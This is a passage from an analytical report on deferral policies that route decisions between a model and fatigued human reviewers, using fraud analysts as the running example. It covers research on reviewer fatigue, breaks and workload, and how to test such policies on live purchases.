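The second experiment with EDA-L2D used chest X-rays. The recurrent version raised the system's average AUC across 14 findings from 0.792 to 0.836. The expert was again simulated, with a pattern over the working week taken from a study of residents' reports.

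That study measured how closely each resident's first report matched the final one, rather than accuracy. Mou and colleagues rescaled the pattern so that accuracy was 69.5% in the worst hour of the week and 88.5% in the best. Those two figures came from radiologists reading for different findings, not from the same people at different hours. The 19-point range was still too small to change the deferral decisions over the week, so they doubled the differences between days and multiplied the differences within each day by three or six. The final accuracy curves range from about 50% to 100%.

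They describe the result as a stress test rather than an estimate of how real radiologists perform. It shows the method can follow a large decline. The failed first attempt may be more informative for a designer, because its 19-point swing is larger than nearly all the declines in studies of people at work.

A similar question applies to the annotator data. Mou and colleagues screened 2,571 people and found nine who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy still fell by more than ten points between the first and second half of their 200 images. They report these nine to show that accuracy drifts even in a simple task. Another nine had equally large falls but failed the checks, including the annotator whose accuracy collapsed.

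Chance alone would produce a few such falls. The annotators were right on 94.9% of images on average. If each had this accuracy throughout, the difference between the two halves would have a standard deviation of 3.1 points. About one person in 2,000 would then show a fall of more than ten points, so chance should produce about one in the screening. But annotators differ in accuracy, and the results of less accurate people vary more. If a tenth of them were right on 85% of images and the rest on 96%, the average would be the same and chance would produce about five large falls.

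Eighteen is more than that, and a collapse like the first annotator's is far too large to be chance, though some of the other falls may be. More than 99% of the annotators had no fall of this size, so the data are better evidence that large declines are rare in short sessions than that they are common.

Smaller declines could be widespread without appearing in the screening, because 200 answers from one person are too few to detect a real fall of two points. Averaging the change over all 2,571 annotators would reveal a fall of that size, since the chance error in the average would be only about 0.06 points. A designer would learn more about typical fatigue from that average than from the most extreme cases.

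The annotators also labelled every image in their session, so their position in it and the number of images they had labelled rose together. We can't tell from the record whether the annotator whose accuracy collapsed after about 120 images would have lasted longer with fewer to label. If the labelling itself caused the collapse, a policy that sent fewer images would delay it, and the learned timetable would be wrong as soon as the policy used it.

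### Recovery and breaks

FALCON assumes that people don't recover within a session, but that they start fresh the next day. EDA-L2D can learn that accuracy rises after lunch, but only if the rise comes at the same point in every session. Neither method schedules breaks for reviewers.

If the analyst can recover during a shift, the timing of deferrals matters even when all cases are equally tiring. Suppose the shift of 100 purchases has a break after the first 50 that fully restores her, and both halves contain the same mix of purchases. If the merchant keeps the old threshold, she handles 24 purchases in each half, and the expected number of correct decisions rises from 86.4 to 88.5. If he raises the threshold so that she gets every purchase on which the model is less than 84% accurate, she handles 36 in each half, and the expected number rises to 90.7.

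The gain depends on both halves of the shift having a similar number of deferrals. If all 48 purchases under the old threshold came before the break, by the last one she would be as tired as in a shift without a break. A separate cap for each half would prevent this without the merchant needing a policy that tracks her fatigue. It is optimistic to assume that she recovers fully during the break, though the English mammogram readers' callback rate mostly recovered after one.

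A policy can also choose when the operator takes a break. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (Gupta and Srivastava, 2022) models an operator working through a queue, such as luggage at an airport scanner. Her mental strain tends to rise while she works, almost twice as fast if she inspects carefully, and to fall while she rests. She works fastest at a moderate level of strain. For each task, the system can recommend that she inspect carefully, inspect normally, skip the task, or rest until her strain returns to that level.

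Under the best policy in the numerical example, the operator inspects carefully when she is near her best level and few tasks are waiting, and inspects normally when the queue is longer. If her strain is too high, she rests while the queue is short. A fraud team could roughly follow this policy by taking breaks in quiet periods. In the model, however, strain only makes the operator slower, and a careful inspection is worth the same however tired she is. The merchant would have to add any loss of accuracy to the model himself.

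*Fatigue and task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification* (Seraj, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025, *IEEE Control Systems Letters*) models both accuracy and recovery. It extends the batch method of Kaza and colleagues to a series of batches. The reviewer's sensitivity and false-positive rate depend on her load in the current batch and her level of fatigue, which ranges over four levels from 0 (fresh) to 3 (exhausted).

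In their example, each batch has 20 cases, and the number a reviewer gets affects her chance of moving between fatigue levels. At level 1, a reviewer who gets up to five cases has a 30% chance of recovering by the next batch and a 20% chance of becoming more tired. With six to ten cases, her chance of recovering falls to 10% and her chance of becoming more tired rises to 60%. With more than ten she can't recover, and she never recovers from level 3. With five cases and an even mix of positives and negatives, a fresh reviewer is right on 81% of cases and an exhausted one on 53%.

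For each possible load, the policy picks the cases with the highest referral indices, as before. It then adds the expected cost of all later batches, given the fatigue this load is likely to cause, and chooses the load with the lowest total. To estimate the later costs, it works backwards from the last batch and averages over 1,000 simulated batches.

Seraj and colleagues compared this policy with one that considers the reviewer's current fatigue but ignores how the current load affects later fatigue. Over a few batches, the two policies had about the same loss. Over ten, planning ahead led to a clearly lower loss because the reviewer made far fewer serious errors and the automation made only slightly more. In one simulated run, the reviewer became exhausted under the short-sighted policy, while planning ahead kept her load low enough to avoid this.

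These results come from simulation, with parameters that Seraj and colleagues chose as an example. Permanent exhaustion makes short-sighted decisions especially harmful. The policy also requires the reviewer's fatigue level at every step, taken from her own ratings or from measurements such as heart rate. A fraud team usually knows only how many alerts she has handled and for how long.

A plain cap might provide much of the benefit here too. In the example, a reviewer who starts fresh and gets five cases in every batch has a 13% chance of being exhausted by the tenth batch. If she gets six, the chance is 91%, because the sixth case moves her into the next band of load. A merchant who knew where that band began could limit every batch to five. Seraj and colleagues did not report testing a constant load, although Kaza and colleagues had found that one did almost as well as a varying load within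 single batches.

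## Deciding whether to model load, and testing the result

A merchant can choose among four kinds of deferral policy. The simplest treats the analyst's accuracy as fixed and caps the number of purchases she receives. The merchant should move to a more complex policy only if his own measurements show that it would improve enough decisions to justify the effort.

| Policy | What it requires | What would justify it |
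|---|---|---|
| Plain cap | Her accuracy when she works at the cap | Nothing further: this is the default |
| Constant load chosen from an accuracy curve | Her accuracy at two or more randomly assigned loads | A fall large enough to change the best number to send |
| Timetable by hour | Her accuracy at each hour, at equal load | The same large pattern in separate weeks |
| Policy that tracks each reviewer | Frequent, prompt checks of her answers | Large changes that a timetable would miss |

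### What each step up has to show

With a plain cap, the merchant needs one accuracy figure. He should measure it while the analyst is working at the cap, not in a pilot with a lighter workload.

A merchant can decide whether to choose the load from a curve by comparing an analyst's accuracy under randomly assigned high and low caps on alerts. If accuracy is about the same under both, the merchant can keep the high cap. If it falls under the high cap, the merchant can calculate the best number of alerts to send. Detecting a five-point fall takes about 180 hours of analysts' time, so a merchant with few alerts may do better to choose a cautious cap instead.

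A timetable is worthwhile only if the analyst's accuracy varies a great deal over the day. Suppose the model's accuracy ranges from 55% to 95% in both a morning and an evening batch of 200 purchases, and the analyst reviews 200 of the 400. She is right on 87% in the morning and 83% in the evening, however many she reviews. Under the best timetable she reviews 110 in the morning and 90 in the evening, which yields only 0.2 more correct decisions than reviewing 100 from each batch. The gain grows with the square of the difference between her morning and evening accuracy, so it would be 5.0 correct decisions if she were right on 95% in the morning and 75% in the evening.

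The pattern may also differ from what the merchant expects. At the Shanghai hospital, senior radiologists corrected fewer reports from the second half of each shift, so a timetable designed around a decline in accuracy late in the shift might have moved work into the half with more corrections.

A tracking policy helps only if an analyst's accuracy changes in ways that a timetable can't predict. In tests with simulated experts, Mou and colleagues found that a timetable achieved most of the benefit. In identifying hateful tweets, the timetable raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points and tracking by 0.9 to 1.4.

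Stable differences between real reviewers may matter more than each reviewer's changes from day to day. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), the study of airport baggage screeners described earlier, used software that added images of threats to some X-rays. Differences between screeners explained 9.9% of the variation in whether they caught these threats, while differences between one screener's sessions explained 3.4%.

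A merchant can account for stable differences between analysts by giving each her own accuracy figure, even under a plain cap. Tracking would also have been difficult at the airport, because screeners saw only about five added threats per session, too few to tell a real drop in accuracy from chance.

### The cost of a wrong curve

In the earlier batch of 200 purchases, the model's accuracy rises from about 55% on the hardest to 95% on the easiest. The analyst's accuracy starts at 95% and falls by 0.1 percentage points for each purchase she receives. The table shows the expected number of correct decisions if her accuracy actually falls at that rate, twice as fast, or not at all.

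| Fall in accuracy per purchase | Send 100 | Send all 200 | Send the best number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180.1 | 190.0 | 190.0 (200 sent) |
| 0.001 | 170.1 | 150.0 | 170.1 (100 sent) |
| 0.002 | 160.1 | 110.0 | 163.5 (66 or 67 sent) |

If her accuracy doesn't fall, sending her 100 purchases instead of 200 loses 9.9 correct decisions. If it falls by 0.001 per purchase and the merchant ignores this, he loses 20.1. If it falls twice as fast as he thinks, sending 100 loses only 3.4 compared with the best number.

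In this example, ignoring a real fall in her accuracy costs about twice as much as allowing for one that doesn't exist. If the merchant must send her either 100 or 200 purchases, he should send 100 if he thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that her accuracy falls by 0.001 per purchase. That would be a 20-point fall over a batch of 200, and studies of people at work rarely found one so large, so he might reasonably put the chance below a third.

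He can also compromise by sending her 140 purchases. This loses 3.5 correct decisions if her accuracy doesn't fall and 3.2 if it falls by 0.001 per purchase. It would lose 16.2 if her accuracy fell twice as fast, so he should first rule out a fall that steep.

The asymmetry depends on the model being good at the easier purchases. It is right on 85% of the easiest 100. Suppose its accuracy instead stopped rising at 75%, so that it was right on 75% of them. If her accuracy fell by 0.001 per purchase, 100 would still be the best number to send, and sending all 200 would lose 10 correct decisions. If her accuracy didn't fall, sending 100 would lose 20. The two mistakes lose the same number of correct decisions when the model is right on 80% of the easiest 100.

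### Changing the work instead

The merchant could try to prevent the decline in accuracy instead of modelling it. Breaks are the cheapest way to try, and they reduce fatigue, but there is little evidence that they improve accuracy. In *Take a break*, Partridge, Taib and colleagues (2023) had 45 British mammogram readers examine 40 cases each, which took nearly two hours. Readers without a break reported more fatigue and blinked more slowly than those who had one, but both groups were right on 87% of cases.

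Median sensitivity fell from 100% in the first half of the session to 90% in the second among readers without a break, and stayed at 92% among those who took one. The fall could be due to chance, since each half contained only about ten cancers. The researchers also didn't assign breaks at random, and the two groups came mostly from different hospitals.

Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found that ten-minute breaks made no difference to performance in an hour of simulated baggage screening, though screeners who took breaks felt less distress. *The impact of rest breaks on subjective fatigue in physicians*, a study at a Vienna hospital, found that doctors felt less tired after a break, but their fatigue still rose over the shift. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue against compulsory breaks for mammogram readers, who called back more women after a break without detecting more cancers.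 They recommend that readers work in uninterrupted sessions and choose the length themselves.

Limits on continuous work may matter more when the pace is high. In the 2023 airport study, screeners who could continue for up to an hour caught 85.5% of added threats, and those who kept to the usual 20 minutes caught 85.7%.

In the longer sessions, the share declined only at a high pace. At a load one standard deviation above average, the published estimates imply that it fell from about 87% to 81% between one standard deviation before the average time and one standard deviation after it. Buser and colleagues also describe an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, in which screeners viewing more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of threats at first and 87% after half an hour.

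A merchant might therefore limit the pace, or shorten sessions only on busy days. The benefit could be small, because screeners in the 2023 study viewed only 15% of images under a high load. They could also stop when they felt tired, so the results may not apply to analysts who can't.

Shorter shifts can increase errors if they leave fewer people to do the same work. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) compared two schedules for residents in six American pediatric intensive care units. One included some shifts of 24 hours or more, and the other limited shifts to 16 hours. Residents slept almost four hours more per week on the shorter shifts, but serious errors rose from 79.0 to 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days.

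Residents averaged 8.8 patients each under the shorter shifts, up from 6.7. Errors rose at the three units that already had the most patients per resident and fell at the one that had the fewest. This suggests that workload cancelled out the benefit of sleep, but the trial can't prove it. When the researchers adjusted for workload, their estimates ranged from 46% fewer errors on the shorter shifts to 32% more, depending on how they modeled workload.

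In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, residents made 36% more serious errors on a schedule with 24-hour shifts. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts*, that trial held workload constant. But *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, French advice on staffing intensive care units, cites a study that found no difference in adverse events between 12-, 16- and 24-hour schedules. If a merchant cut shifts from eight hours to six without hiring anyone, each analyst would get a third more alerts per hour.

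The effect of hiring is more predictable if accuracy depends on load. In the batch of 200, adding a second analyst with the same accuracy curve would raise the best total of correct decisions from 170.1 to 176.7, with each analyst taking about 66 purchases.

The merchant could instead have both analysts review the same purchases and use the model to settle disagreements. The best total would then be 175.2, with each analyst reviewing about 130 purchases. Double review would take almost twice the work for a slightly worse result. Even that result assumes that the analysts and the model err independently, but two analysts may well fall for the same scam.

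### Testing a policy on live purchases

A live test should compare the new policy with a plain cap. If the merchant compared it only with unlimited deferral, he might credit the new policy with gains that any cap would have produced. Both policies should rank purchases the same way. When he tests a timetable or a tracking policy, both policies should also have the same average number of reviews per shift, so that extra reviewing can't explain the result.

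In a crossover by shift, the whole team works under one policy for a shift and under the other for a matching shift. For example, software could randomly choose which policy to use on the first of two successive Tuesday evenings, and the team would use the other on the second. Every analyst then works under both policies, on the same weekdays and at the same hours. The team should clear its backlog between shifts so that work left over from one policy doesn't add to the load under the other.

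Alternating policies by shift can miss slow changes in how people work. Landrigan and colleagues gave each hospital unit four months to get used to a schedule, collected data for eight months, and then repeated this with the other schedule. The units started in pairs, with the two units in each pair on different schedules. If a fraud team takes days to settle into a new pace, the merchant could alternate policies in four-week blocks and discard the first week of data from each.

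The main outcome should be the cost of all errors, including the model's. Suppose an analyst reviews ten purchases late in her shift and is right on 80%, so she makes two errors on average. A new policy sends her only two of them, on which she is 90% accurate, and leaves eight to a model that is right on 70%. Her expected errors fall from 2.0 to 0.2, but the system's total rises from 2.0 to 2.6. To measure the system's errors, the merchant needs a random sample of the model's decisions, which a rested analyst should check.

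He should also report errors on all purchases that arrive in the last two hours of the shift, whoever decides them. A policy meant to counter fatigue should have its largest effect then, and a gain early in the shift could hide a loss at the end.

The number of purchases he needs for the test depends on which policies he compares. In the batch of 200, sending 100 purchases gives 170.1 correct decisions and sending all 200 gives 150.0. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, he would need about 250 purchases with known outcomes under each policy. Sending 133 gives 167.9 correct decisions, and he would need about 17,000 purchases under each policy to have the same chance of distinguishing that from 170.1. He would need more purchases for either comparison if errors within a shift are correlated.

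Taylor-Phillips and Stinton recommend building random assignment into routine software to make very large trials affordable, as the English breast-screening programme has done. If the merchant can't run a test large enough to show that the complex policy is better, he should keep the cap.

The person running the test should set stopping rules before it begins. Aviation authorities allowed the airport study only if the researchers monitored detection regularly and stopped the study at once if it threatened security. In the hospital trial, a safety board regularly reviewed the data.

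Suppose the fraud team normally catches 85% of test frauds and sees 40 of them a week. A rule that stops the test if the team catches 29 or fewer in a week would have about a 30% chance of stopping a harmless test over 12 weeks. With a limit of 27, that chance is 5%. If the new policy lowered the team's sensitivity to 65%, a limit of 27 would still have about a 70% chance of stopping the test in any given week. A single very costly fraud that the new policy clearly caused should also pause the test, whatever the weekly count.

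### Failures to watch for

A policy that stops sending purchases to a tired analyst can't detect her recovery. The merchant may notice that deferrals to her drop one evening and stay low the next morning. The occasional test cases that Mou and colleagues suggest would reveal her recovery slowly, because distinguishing 90% accuracy from 70% takes about 33 checked answers, or two full shifts at two test cases an hour. The policy should therefore assume that she has recovered after a night off and use test cases to correct that assumption over time.

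Modelling fatigue can also leave more purchases to the model late in a shift, when tired analysts are least likely to notice its mistakes. A warning sign is a rise in both coverage and the model's error rate during those hours. Mou and colleagues want experts to remain able to override the model, but analysts can't override decisions they never see. The merchant can require a minimum number of reviews every hour and have a rested analyst check a sample of the night's decisions in the morning. That analyst could also review purchases that can wait.

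Reviewers may change their pace in response to the policy. Airport screeners sped up when their load was high, and fraud analysts might hurry if they can go home once they reach the cap. Some might slow down if the policy sends fewer purchases to slow analysts. A shift in review times in the weeks after a policy change is a sign of this. The accuracy curve from before the change may then be wrong, so the merchant should measure it again after analysts have settled in. The merchant should also avoid tying pay or finishing times to the number of reviews.

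Mou and colleagues warn that the records a tracking policy needs could become a tool for staff surveillance, and say they should be used only for the deferral decision. The danger is real if individual scores appear in performance reviews or if analysts try to spot the test cases. The scores would often be unfair as well, because the best analysts may get the hardest purchases and a few dozen test cases give little information about one person.

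The merchant can reduce the risk by showing managers only team averages and deleting individual records after a fixed period. Another reason to prefer a plain cap, a constant load or a timetable is that all three can work with team averages. If he has to assess individual analysts, he can do so openly, giving everyone the same set of purchases to review.
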